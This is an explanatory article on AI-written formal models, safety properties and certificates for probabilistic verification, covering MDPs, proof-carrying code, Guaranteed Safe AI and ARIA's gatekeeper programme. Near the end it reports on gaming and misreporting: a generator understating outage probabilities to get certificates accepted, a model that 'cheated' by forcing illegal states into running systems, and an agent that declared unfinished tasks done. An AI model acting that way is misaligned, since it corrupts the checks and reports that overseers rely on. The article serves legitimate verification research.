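# Using AI Systems to Build Formal Models, Abstractions and Safety Certificates

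## Models, properties, certificates and checkers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer writes the system description and the requirement in precise language, then runs a program to determine whether the description satisfies the requirement. People have mostly written both by hand. Several research groups now propose having language models and other learned systems write them, with a checking program to reject faulty work. The main question about these proposals is how much faulty work the program can reject, and answering it requires a few concepts from verification theory.

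When a system's behaviour is partly random, a requirement usually limits a probability. For example, the probability that a server takes more than a second to respond must be at most 0.02. Probabilistic model checking is the branch of verification that handles such requirements. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field's first algorithms to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised programs correct. Engineers have since applied it to wireless protocols, airbags, pacemakers and, more recently, robots. The general-purpose tools are PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset.

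### A model of an agent that installs updates

The usual model of a system that involves both chance and choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions, so the state must include any history that matters. The choices may be the system's own decisions, or they may represent something the modeler doesn't want to assign probabilities to, such as the order in which processes run or an attacker's moves. An MDP that describes how the world responds to a system's actions is an environment model.

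As an example, a software agent installs updates on a server. The server can be in one of four states: working, degraded, done (the update is in place) or outage. A run ends when the server reaches done or outage.

| State | Action | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| working | fast | done 0.90, degraded 0.10 |
| working | careful | done 0.50, working 0.49, degraded 0.01 |
| degraded | repair | working 0.95, outage 0.05 |
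| degraded | continue | done 0.80, outage 0.20 |

Following the conventions in PRISM's manual, the same model looks like this as input for the tool:

```
mdp
module agent
  // 0 working, 1 degraded, 2 done, 3 outage
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [fast]     s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=2) + 0.10:(s'=1);
  [careful]  s=0 -> 0.50:(s'=2) + 0.49:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=1);
  [repair]   s=1 -> 0.95:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=3);
  [continue] s=1 -> 0.80:(s'=2) + 0.20:(s'=3);
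  [stop]     s>1 -> true;
endmodule
label "outage" = s=3;
```

Each command has an action in square brackets, a condition under which that action is available, and a list of outcomes with their probabilities, where s' is the next value of s. The last command only keeps a finished run in its current state. The label at the bottom marks the states that count as harm.

### Policies and the probability of an outage

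A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. The choice may depend on the whole history of the run or, if the policy is memoryless, only on the current state. Once a policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability. The most important of these probabilities for safety is the reachability probability, the chance that a run ever enters a given set of states.

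The update agent has two choices in working and two in degraded, which makes four memoryless policies. Take the one that always picks "careful" and "repair". Write w for the probability of an eventual outage from working and d for the same probability from degraded. Reading off the table, with outage counting as 1 and done as 0:

w = 0.49w + 0.01d

d = 0.95w + 0.05

Substituting the second line into the first gives 0.5005w = 0.0005, so w = 1/1001, or about 0.001. For "fast" and "continue" the sum is shorter: d = 0.20 and w = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. All four policies, starting from working:

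| In working | In degraded | Probability of an outage | Average number of actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fast | continue | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| fast | repair | 0.0055 | 1.2 |
| careful | continue | 0.0039 | 2.0 |
| careful | repair | 0.0010 | 2.0 |

The worst policy is thus about twenty times as dangerous as the best, and a little less than twice as quick.

An agent could also keep a log of past failures, or flip a coin between actions, and there are infinitely many policies of that sort. They do not widen the range. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, note that memoryless policies without coin flips suffice for the highest and the lowest reachability probability in a finite MDP. So 0.02 and 1/1001 are the true extremes. (Other properties are less obliging. If the question were about an outage within the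 first five actions, the worst policy might have to count its steps.)

### What a model checker computes

Listing every policy soon becomes impractical, since twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million policies. Model checkers instead solve Bellman equations, one per state. A state's worst-case probability is the largest value among its actions, and an action's value is the average of the next states' probabilities, weighted by how likely each next state is. A common way to solve the equations is to start with 1 for outage and 0 for every other state, then apply them repeatedly. In the update model, the first round gives degraded the value 0.20, the second gives working the value 0.02, and the third changes nothing.

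The best case uses the smallest value among the actions instead of the largest. The value of working then goes 0, 0.0005, 0.000745, 0.00087 and so on, approaching 1/1001 but never reaching it, so a tool that works this way has to stop at an approximate value. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, give Storm's default precision as 10⁻⁶. When they loosened it to 0.1 on their running example, a children's board game, the computed probability of winning dropped from 0.63 to 0.58.

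Users write queries to the tool as formulas. `Pmax=? [ F "outage" ]` returns the highest probability, over all policies, of eventually (F) reaching a state labelled "outage", and `Pmin=?` returns the lowest. A safety property, a precise statement of what must not happen, replaces the question mark with a bound, as in `P<=0.02 [ F "outage" ]`. According to PRISM's *Property Specification*, such a formula is true of an MDP only if the bound holds for every policy, so an upper bound must hold for the maximum probability. The update model satisfies this formula but would not satisfy it with `<` instead of `<=`, because choosing "fast" and "continue" gives a probability of exactly 0.02.

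### A bound for every policy and a bound for one

As long as the agent can take only the four actions in the table, the probability of an outage cannot exceed 0.02, whether the agent is a careful script, a language model or an attacker who has taken over the account. An operator can rely on this bound without understanding the agent. The figure 0.001 applies to an agent that always picks "careful" in the working state and "repair" in the degraded state, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to believe that the deployed agent does so. Storm can return the policy that attains an optimum along with the number, which helps if the operator can install that policy.

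Often the policy already exists as a neural network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool for checking a language model that makes the decisions in a given MDP. For each state, the tool writes a prompt, turns the reply into an action, and adds only the states that action can lead to. When no new states turn up, it passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. The result is rigorous, but it covers only one language model with one prompt template, one parser for its replies and fixed random seeds. If somebody rewords the prompt, the policy may change, and the old result no longer applies.

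There are options between these two kinds of bound. Suppose the operator needs the probability of an outage to stay below 0.01. The model as a whole fails that test, although three of the four policies pass it. If the operator disables "continue", so that the agent can only repair a degraded server, the worst remaining policy reaches an outage with probability 0.0055. That bound again holds for any agent, as long as the block on "continue" works.

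### Smaller models

Models grow quickly as they include more detail. Even the full board game of Volk and colleagues has around 22,500 states. An abstraction is a smaller model used in place of a larger one. In the best case, it loses nothing of interest. For example, Volk and colleagues cut the number of states in their game by 95 per cent with bisimulation minimisation, which merges states whose future behaviour is the same.

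Cruder ways of shrinking a model can give unsound or useless bounds. Suppose somebody simplifies the update model by deleting the degraded state and sending its share of the probability to done. Outage is then unreachable, so the worst-case probability of an outage is 0. This bound is unsound, because the worst case in the full model is 0.02. Suppose instead that they merge working and degraded into a single state in which all four actions are available. A policy can then keep choosing "repair", with a 0.05 chance of an outage each time, until an outage occurs, so the worst case is 1. The merged model is sound for upper limits on the probability of an outage, because any limit it satisfies also holds in the full model. But the only limit it satisfies is 1, which is useless. Most of the skill in abstraction goes into getting a useful bound out of a small model without giving up soundness.

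### Finding a proof and checking one

Everything so far relies on the model checker being right, and a model checker is a large program. Computer science has a standard way to reduce the amount of code that must be trusted. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input x and return an answer y and a certificate w, which is evidence that y is the right answer for x. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, receives x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is right.

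Their first example is deciding whether one can colour every node of a network red or green so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program that answers yes also supplies the colouring, and the checker tests it on each link. If the answer is no, the program supplies a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. The user has to understand why such a loop rules out a colouring, but not how the program found it or why every network that cannot be coloured this way must contain one.

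A certificate is useful only if it is easier to check than to find, and some natural kinds of evidence are not. To show that an MDP can reach a state with at least a given probability, one might point to a part of the MDP in which the probability is already that high. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019) rejects this as a certificate because confirming the claim for the part is as hard as confirming it for the whole. Chatterjee and colleagues give better certificates for MDPs, which attach numbers to the states and can be checked by a program with simple arithmetic, one state at a time.

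An extreme example from mathematics is the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant in which a small core program called the kernel checks every step. No person could have read it in time to judge it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in under four minutes on 64. For verification purposes, the AI system is a generator, a source of proofs that nobody has to trust because something else checks all of its output.

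Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published a week before the proof, warns that AI-generated Lean code must pass some tests before "checked in Lean" means much. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through four of these tests in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026): the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is that statement, and the proof is valid. Programs can settle the last three. For the first, the communities relied on human experts in number theory and Lean, who had vetted a definition about two lines long and the definitions it depends on.

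The trusted base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold and that nothing else checks. For the Riemann hypothesis, it includes the formal statement, the axioms, the checkers and the machines that ran them. It doesn't include the 17 million lines of proof, because the checkers check those. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers recommend using several independent checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Breitner also wrote one of the checkers that have been formally proved correct.

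The same division applies to the update agent's bound of 0.02. Without a certificate, the trusted base contains the table of probabilities, the label "outage" and the whole model checker. With a certificate, a small checker replaces the model checker, but the table and the label remain in the trusted base. They are also harder to vet than a statement in number theory such as the Riemann hypothesis, whose meaning mathematicians have long agreed on. The 0.10 in the "fast" row is a claim about servers, and reading it cannot show whether it is true.

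### Four things an AI might write

An AI system could write the environment model, the safety property, the abstraction or the certificate, and a mistake in each has different consequences. A correct checker rejects a wrong certificate, so that mistake only wastes some computing time. A checker can catch an unsound abstraction only if the generator must also give it a proof that the small model covers the large one.

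There may be nothing to compare the safety property against. If the server's users would count a whole day in the degraded state as a disaster, the label "outage" leaves out part of what they care about, but every calculation will still run without error. Mistakes in the environment model can go undetected in the same way. Suppose a generator writes 0.98 and 0.02 in the "continue" row where the true figures are 0.80 and 0.20. The probabilities still add up to one, so PRISM accepts the model and computes a worst case over all policies of 0.0055, and a valid certificate exists for that number.

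Small errors in a model can change its results substantially. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die outcome in their board game vary by 1/36 around 1/6. The best achievable chance of winning, which is 0.63 when every outcome has probability exactly 1/6, could then be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80. They remark that this variation affects the chance of winning much more than the player's strategy does.

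Every guarantee from these methods is therefore conditional on the model being right. A checker that accepts a certificate establishes that the property follows from the model, but showing that the model fits the system requires evidence from outside the proof. For the update agent, the full guarantee is that no policy brings about an outage with probability above 0.02, provided that servers degrade, recover and fail with the probabilities in the table and that the agent can take only those four actions.

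## The proposals and what each leaves to be trusted

Current proposals for AI-written models and proofs build on an older method of accepting work from an untrusted source. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code as a way for an operating system to safely run a stranger's machine code next to its own most sensitive code. The operating system's designer publishes a safety policy, and the stranger sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof before it runs the program.

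Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Each filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and needed checking only once, after which the filter ran at full speed. Their tools produced the proofs for these filters automatically, but they regarded automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. The newer proposals give this task, among others, to AI.

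Necula (1997) says in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the receiver still has to trust the short program that checks proofs and the soundness of the receiver's own policy, but not the sender's honesty or competence. If somebody alters the program or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. McConnell and colleagues claim the same resistance to tampering for certifying algorithms, provided the checker works from the original input. Without that input, a checker for a sorting program could test only whether the output is in order, and could accept a sorted list of the wrong numbers.

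In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built the smallest useful system of this kind that they could and counted its trusted lines of code. It had fewer than 2,700, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for various Java virtual machines, which also run code from strangers. Of the system's trusted lines, 1,865 specify what has to be proved, which is that the program never executes an illegal instruction or uses memory outside a given range. This specification has to be trusted because, they write, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." The safety property itself takes up only 105 lines of the specification, while 1,465 describe the processor that runs the program, so more than half of the trusted base is an environment model.

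Their processor model covered only part of the instruction set, and the safety policy treated every other instruction as illegal. The gaps could therefore make the checker reject a safe program but never accept an unsafe one. Gaps in a model of a server or a power grid are usually more dangerous, because a failure the modeler forgot has probability zero in the model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. The 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

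- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings (an environment model)
- a safety specification, which describes what effects are acceptable (a safety property)
- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model

The world model is there because most harm happens outside the AI system. Without it, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. It could show that the update agent never chooses "continue", but not that the server is unlikely to go down.

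The definition also sets two conditions that no proof can confirm. The specification should express society's limits on risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, if feasible, do so by allowing for more outcomes than can really happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each of the three components by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. Each component has its own scale, so level 4 on one is not equivalent to level 4 on another.

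| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none, only assumptions implicit in training | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | black-box simulator learned from data | verdicts of human judges | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | learned distribution over causal models, tested against human-made ones | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard set of tests |
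| 3 | causal models, possibly AI-generated, with a full audit by experts | handwritten, for limited properties | randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | proven sound abstraction of the laws of physics | logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written, with a human audit of every part | the same, using the system's internal states as well |
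| 6 | | handwritten, for comprehensive properties | search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Ordinary testing, however thorough, stays near the bottom of the scale.

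The paper gives AI a role in all three components. Language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, meaning code that includes random choices. People could read such a program, and the AI would do most of the work, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. They doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly. They suggest that the model leave human behaviour open, as a Markov decision process leaves open the choice of actions, and that the specification be required to hold for every behaviour in a given set.

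For specifications, AI systems could propose candidates, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates disagree. A specification that works in ordinary situations may still fail when a capable system optimises for it. If the specification replaces harm with something easier to measure, the system may find plans that score well on that measure but still cause harm. For proofs, one proposal is an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and so never gets to act on the outside world.

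AI-written models and specifications need a human audit to reach certain levels on the scales, but AI-written proofs do not. An AI-generated world model reaches level 3 only if experts have audited all of it, and an AI-written specification reaches level 5 only if people have audited every part. A proof must be readable by people to reach level 10, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them.

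They also discuss how much a proof guarantees when the world model may be wrong, partly in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, the bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world.

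### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system is the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has £59 million in backing according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme's original thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent operate only within agreed limits. The plan had three AI components. The first would build the mathematical model and the specifications, the second would search for proofs, and the third would train a neural network that was easy to verify. In the server example, the first would write the table of probabilities and the label "outage", the second would certify the bound, and the third would produce the update agent.

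Under Dalrymple's plan, black-box AI could search for proofs, because a formally verified checker would examine the certificates. The models would be the "root of trust" for the whole certification, so teams of humans had to audit them, and the modeling language had to be understandable to humans. The plan aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and, for safety guarantees, verifiers at levels 7 to 9. Level 7 is one level below what Dalrymple and colleagues require for a strong guarantee.

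The programme also had a political aim. Rival developers might find it rational to adopt this approach together if researchers agreed that it could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, yield more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

ARIA has since changed much of this plan. It invited organisations to apply by 1 October 2025 for a single £18 million grant to do the machine-learning work, then cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive soon without it.

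*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the second version of the thesis, set out the new plan in May 2026, after Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director. The £18 million has gone to an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA has dropped a planned funding call for systems such as power grids and supply chains. According to ARIA, the gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface, at a time when it seemed possible that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but developers have since done so.

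ARIA says it chose cybersecurity for urgency and speed, but the choice also makes the trusted base easier to examine, because processors and programming languages have written definitions, unlike the behaviour of a supply chain. Some of the environment still has to be modeled. When Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how to verify a translation from one programming language to another, their world model includes a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. Ammann also wants to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

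### Which mistakes the checker rejects

Proof-carrying code limits this weakness by having the receiver write the policy and the sender supply only the program and the proof. Appel and colleagues insist on this division because an adversary who could choose the axioms or the theorem could substitute an irrelevant or empty one. In the newer proposals, AI also writes some of what proof-carrying code leaves to the receiver.

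Suppose the operator of the update agent wants a certificate that the probability of an outage is below 0.01 for every policy. No valid certificate exists for the correct table, so a generator that writes only certificates must fail, but one that also writes the table can succeed by understating the chance that "continue" leads to an outage.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. If developers train a generator to get certificates accepted, the training will reinforce writing optimistic models. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple says that a trusted proof kernel gives feedback that is much harder for AI systems to exploit than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He is right about proofs of a fixed statement, but the advantage is much smaller if the AI can also change the statement.

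Mistakes in the other direction are less serious. If the outage probabilities in the table are too high, the bound is needlessly high but still true. The model has to allow for everything the real system might do.

An abstraction must meet the same condition with respect to the larger model, so it must be able to match whatever the larger model can do in one step. Both are mathematical objects, so a generator can prove this and a checker can confirm the proof. The proof would fail for the update model without its degraded state, because the full model can go from degraded to outage and the small one has no such step. An abstraction is part of the trusted base only if it lacks a checked proof. The environment model always has to be trusted, because the real server is not a mathematical object and no proof can show that the model matches it. The proof for a level 4 model would leave only the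 laws of physics and the system's physical description to trust, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to take an immense amount of computation.

| Artifact | What can check it | What remains in the trusted base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate | the checker, in full | the checker, its logic and the machine it runs on |
| Abstraction with a proof | the checker, in full | nothing beyond the larger model |
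| Abstraction without a proof | tests and human review | the abstraction |
| Environment model | expert audit, comparison with data, monitoring during use | the claim that reality is no worse than the model |
| Safety property | review by the people it affects, searches for counterexamples | the claim that it covers the harm they care about |
| Policy | the checker, if the certificate covers that policy | the claim that the deployed policy is the verified one |

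The last row is easy to overlook. As Ammann points out, a regulator or customer who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. A bound that holds for every policy avoids this problem.

Monitoring during use can catch some of the errors that the checker misses. Both Dalrymple and Ammann want software that compares incoming observations with the model and flags anomalies, and the original thesis adds a backup policy to switch to when verification of the main one fails. If "fast" degraded the server in 30 per cent of runs instead of 10, a monitor would soon detect the difference. A wrong probability for a rare failure would take much longer to detect, and might not be detected until the failure happened.

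Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One branch of the programme is therefore about helping people examine those parts, with tools that bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. AI would do much of this work too. Ammann assumes that AI agents can speed up formal verification without anyone having to trust them blindly, but concedes that the size of the benefit still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". An unreliable AI modeler saves very little time if the experts auditing its work have to re-estimate every probability in a generated table.

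## Having an AI write the environment model

The knowledge that goes into an environment model is usually scattered across source code, manuals, log files and the memories of the people who run the system. Turning it into states and transitions is slow. For real software, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SysMoBench* that this takes months to years. A language model can write a first draft far faster if it has the right material.

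### Sources, language and level of detail

Each source of information leaves something out. Code shows what the software does, including its bugs, but not how often a disk fails. Manuals describe what the designers intended. Logs record what happened, but most of it is routine. Experienced operators remember rare failures but can give only rough frequencies. For the update agent, the installer's code would supply the actions and the logs would supply most of the probabilities, but perhaps only an engineer would know that an update once took down a working server.

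Logs usually need shortening, because most entries repeat each other and a language model can read only a limited amount of text. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators of Atari games from recorded play. They gave it mainly moments of unusual change, such as an object disappearing, along with a file on the game's layout and controls. On the maze game Montezuma's Revenge, the simulator predicted exactly where the player would end up for 48.7 per cent of the chosen actions, compared with 0.3 per cent for an earlier method. A sample of unusual moments is good for discovering rules but misleading for estimating probabilities, because it overstates how often rare events happen.

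The choice of modeling language depends on the property. A limit on a probability calls for PRISM's language or JANI, an exchange format that several probabilistic model checkers can read. For software with many processes running at once, engineers often use TLA+, in which a model, called a specification, consists of variables, their starting values and the actions that change them. The model checker TLC explores every state the model can reach and tests whether certain conditions, called invariants, hold in all of them. TLA+ has no probabilities, so it could show that an outage is possible but not that its probability is at most 0.02. One can also write a simulator in an ordinary language such as Python, but it normally yields only sample runs, which cannot prove a bound for every policy.

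The language model's proficiency in the specification language also matters. Cheng and colleagues asked four language models to describe a simple lock in Alloy and PAT, which are less common than TLA+. Only one wrote an Alloy model that parsed, and none wrote a PAT model that did. Some of the failed PAT models contained PRISM syntax.

The prompt should then list what to include and what to leave out. One of the systems Cheng and colleagues used is Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The servers use the Raft protocol to elect a leader and agree on the order of changes. The Etcd prompt requires elections, heartbeat messages and the copying of log entries, and excludes snapshots and changes to the set of servers. Every exclusion becomes part of the trusted base. For example, a proof about this model would not cover a failure during a snapshot.

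### Generating, running and repairing

Most systems generate models in a loop. The language model writes a draft, a parser and a model checker try to run it, and any error messages go back to the language model for another attempt. Worked examples in the prompt help a lot. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) tests the translation of Python programs into TLA+ and reports that the average share of generated models that ran rose from 9 to 27 per cent with them.

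The loop removes only the errors that its tools can detect. In *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that language models generally do well on syntax but struggle to get the meaning right. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case. They accept a generated simulator if it parses, runs in a sandbox and never breaks its declared invariants. Every program written by a small language model with 3 billion parameters passed these checks, but none had all the rules right.

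Human reviewers can catch more errors if they can see where each part of the model came from. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study by Jha and colleagues in which the language model also writes a map from elements of the code to elements of the model, so that a person can audit it.

### Trace validation

Trace validation compares a model with recordings of the real system. In SysMoBench, a benchmark for AI-written TLA+ models, it works roughly as follows:

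1. Engineers add logging statements to the system's code, so that each important action records its name and the new values of the main variables.
2. They run the system and keep the logs, called traces.
3. A language model matches the names in the log to the names in the generated model.
4. TLC searches for a path through the model that agrees with the trace line by line.
5. If there is no such path, the benchmark records where the trace and the model part ways.

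For the update agent, a trace such as "working, fast, degraded, repair, working, careful, done" passes because the table of probabilities allows each step. The trace "working, fast, outage" fails because the table has no such transition.

*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) describes a version of the test that cuts each trace into windows containing a state, an action and the next state. The checker starts the model in the earlier state, applies the action and checks whether the later state results. This gives a separate score for every action, so a mistake near the start of a trace doesn't hide how well the model handles the rest.

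Trace validation finds behaviour that the model lacks, if that behaviour occurs in the traces, but not behaviour that the model wrongly allows. A model in which anything can happen at any time would accept every trace. Allowing too much is the less dangerous mistake when the model is used to set an upper limit on harm, and invariants can often expose it. For example, an overly permissive model of a lock will reach a state in which two processes hold the lock at once.

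Step 3 uses a language model, so the check itself depends partly on AI. Cheng and colleagues inspected the matches and found them correct. They also took correct models of two systems and made ten variants with different names and levels of detail, all of which got perfect scores. This is good evidence that the matching doesn't reject correct models, but they would have needed variants with deliberate mistakes to test whether it ever accepts wrong ones.

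### Scores on real systems

SysMoBench covers eleven systems, from a 175-line queue to 5,360 lines of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. It has four measures:

- syntax: whether the model parses, with partial credit for individual actions
- execution: the share of the model's actions that TLC can run without errors
- conformance: the share of the system's logged actions that trace validation reproduces without errors
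- invariants: the share of expert-written properties that hold in the model

Only models that parse and run go on to the last two tests. Cheng and colleagues tried four language models from 2025, took the best of five attempts and allowed three rounds of repair. The table shows percentages for Claude Sonnet 4, which did best overall. It either reads the code and writes a model (the direct method) or converts the code statement by statement and then assembles the pieces (the translation method).

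| System | Lines of code | Method | Syntax | Execution | Conformance | Invariants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spinlock (a simple lock) | 213 | direct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spinlock | 213 | translation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Etcd Raft | 2,159 | direct | 100 | 25 | 8 | 69 |
| Etcd Raft | 2,159 | translation | 100 | 67 | 15 | 92 |
| Distributed queue | 175 | direct | 100 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
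| Distributed queue | 175 | translation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| ZooKeeper leader election | 5,360 | either | 100 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

None of the other three language models produced an Etcd model that reached the conformance test. Another method, which gave the language models only traces and no code, never produced a model that ran. Unclear code can be a difficulty as well as size. The queue is the smallest system, but a compiler generated its code, and many of the variable names are meaningless.

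The translated model of the queue satisfies every invariant but reproduces none of the recorded actions. Someone who ran only the model checker would not have discovered that the model does not match the system.

In a 2026 post for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the benchmark's team explains that language models tend to write the textbook version of a protocol. They reproduce Raft's general design but miss how Etcd splits a particular action into several steps. This is a serious problem for verification because textbook protocols are usually correct, so a formal model of one will tend to satisfy its safety properties even when the code has bugs.

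Imperfect models can still find bugs. Without any hints, AI-written models of older code reproduced known bugs in five of the systems, including one in which a failed attempt to take a lock released the lock. An engineer can confirm a suspected bug by looking at the code, but can't confirm a result of "no bugs found" that way.

Newer systems do much better. The translation method in the table is an early version of Specula, an agent for modeling system code. *Specula* (2026) presents a later version built on Claude Opus 4.8. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, it still scored 90 per cent on both conformance and invariants across five software projects. These projects are not the same as the systems in the table, so the comparison with Etcd's 15 per cent is rough, but conformance has clearly improved a lot. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, TLC could run only about half of the actions, and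 the agent often declared the task done before finishing it.

*Specula* also reports that a weaker language model, when it had to reproduce bugs in the real software, cheated in six cases by forcing illegal states into the running system. A generator could cheat at trace validation in the same way if it could edit the logs or the system that produces them, so it should not be able to change either.

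### Models written from a description

When a system doesn't exist yet, the AI has no code to read and no traces to compare with its model, which makes the task harder. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on this task. Each wrote TLA+ models from 100 English descriptions, with one attempt per description and no repair. A TLA+ model counted as correct if TLC could run it with a configuration written in advance and found no violation of the properties named in that configuration.

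| Language model | Valid TLA+ | Correct | Correct when told the required names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 4% | higher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% | higher |

The three open-weight models were correct at most 1 per cent of the time. For the three models in the table, correctness fell from 25 per cent on basic descriptions to 2 per cent on harder ones.

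Mismatched names cause much of the gap between valid and correct output. In 64 per cent of these three language models' failures, the TLA+ was well formed but its names did not match those in the configuration. Anyone using a language model in practice can supply the names, so 26 per cent is a fairer figure for Claude Opus 4.5 than 16. A repair loop and a newer language model would probably raise it further. But "correct" is a weak standard, because a TLA+ model can satisfy the named properties without behaving like the system in the description.

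### Structure and probabilities

The TLA+ results concern structure, meaning which states and transitions exist. An MDP also needs probabilities. A language model can often recover structure from code or text, but the text rarely contains the frequencies, so the probabilities require different evidence. Structure has to come first because fitting a model to data adjusts the transitions it already has and cannot add a missing one.

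Newcomb and Ochoa, who left out preprints, found only one study in which a language model generated MDPs for model checking: *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (Saccon, De Martini and colleagues, 2025). The language model turns a description of a robot's task into facts and rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. These give the starting state, when each action is available and what effects it may have. A person checks the rules. An ordinary program then tries every available action in every state it can reach, writes the resulting MDP in PRISM's language and sends it to Storm, which finds the best policy.

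Because a program expands the rules into the MDP, the person has to review only the rules, not the MDP, which had up to 2,027 states in the 15 test cases. GPT-5-mini wrote correct rules in all 15 cases. GPT-4o made some slips, such as writing "ball3" where the rules required "ball3_position".

These scores provide little information about probabilities, because the language model could not work them out and experts had to supply them. In one test, the description states that the robot picks up a ball with probability 0.9. The program also adds two assumptions. If an effect could apply to several objects, the program divides the probability equally among them, and if an effect cannot apply in some state, it assumes that nothing happens. Both are reasonable defaults for stacking blocks, but a reviewer who reads only the rules could miss them, and the second is optimistic when a machine has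 just failed to do something.

*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) takes the probabilities from data instead. It builds simulators of small businesses from written descriptions and recorded runs. A language model writes code for the deterministic rules, such as the cost of a purchase, and a search keeps revisions that predict the recordings better. The language model also proposes a graph of which random quantities influence which others. A second search revises the graph to fit the data better, and neural networks then learn the distributions.

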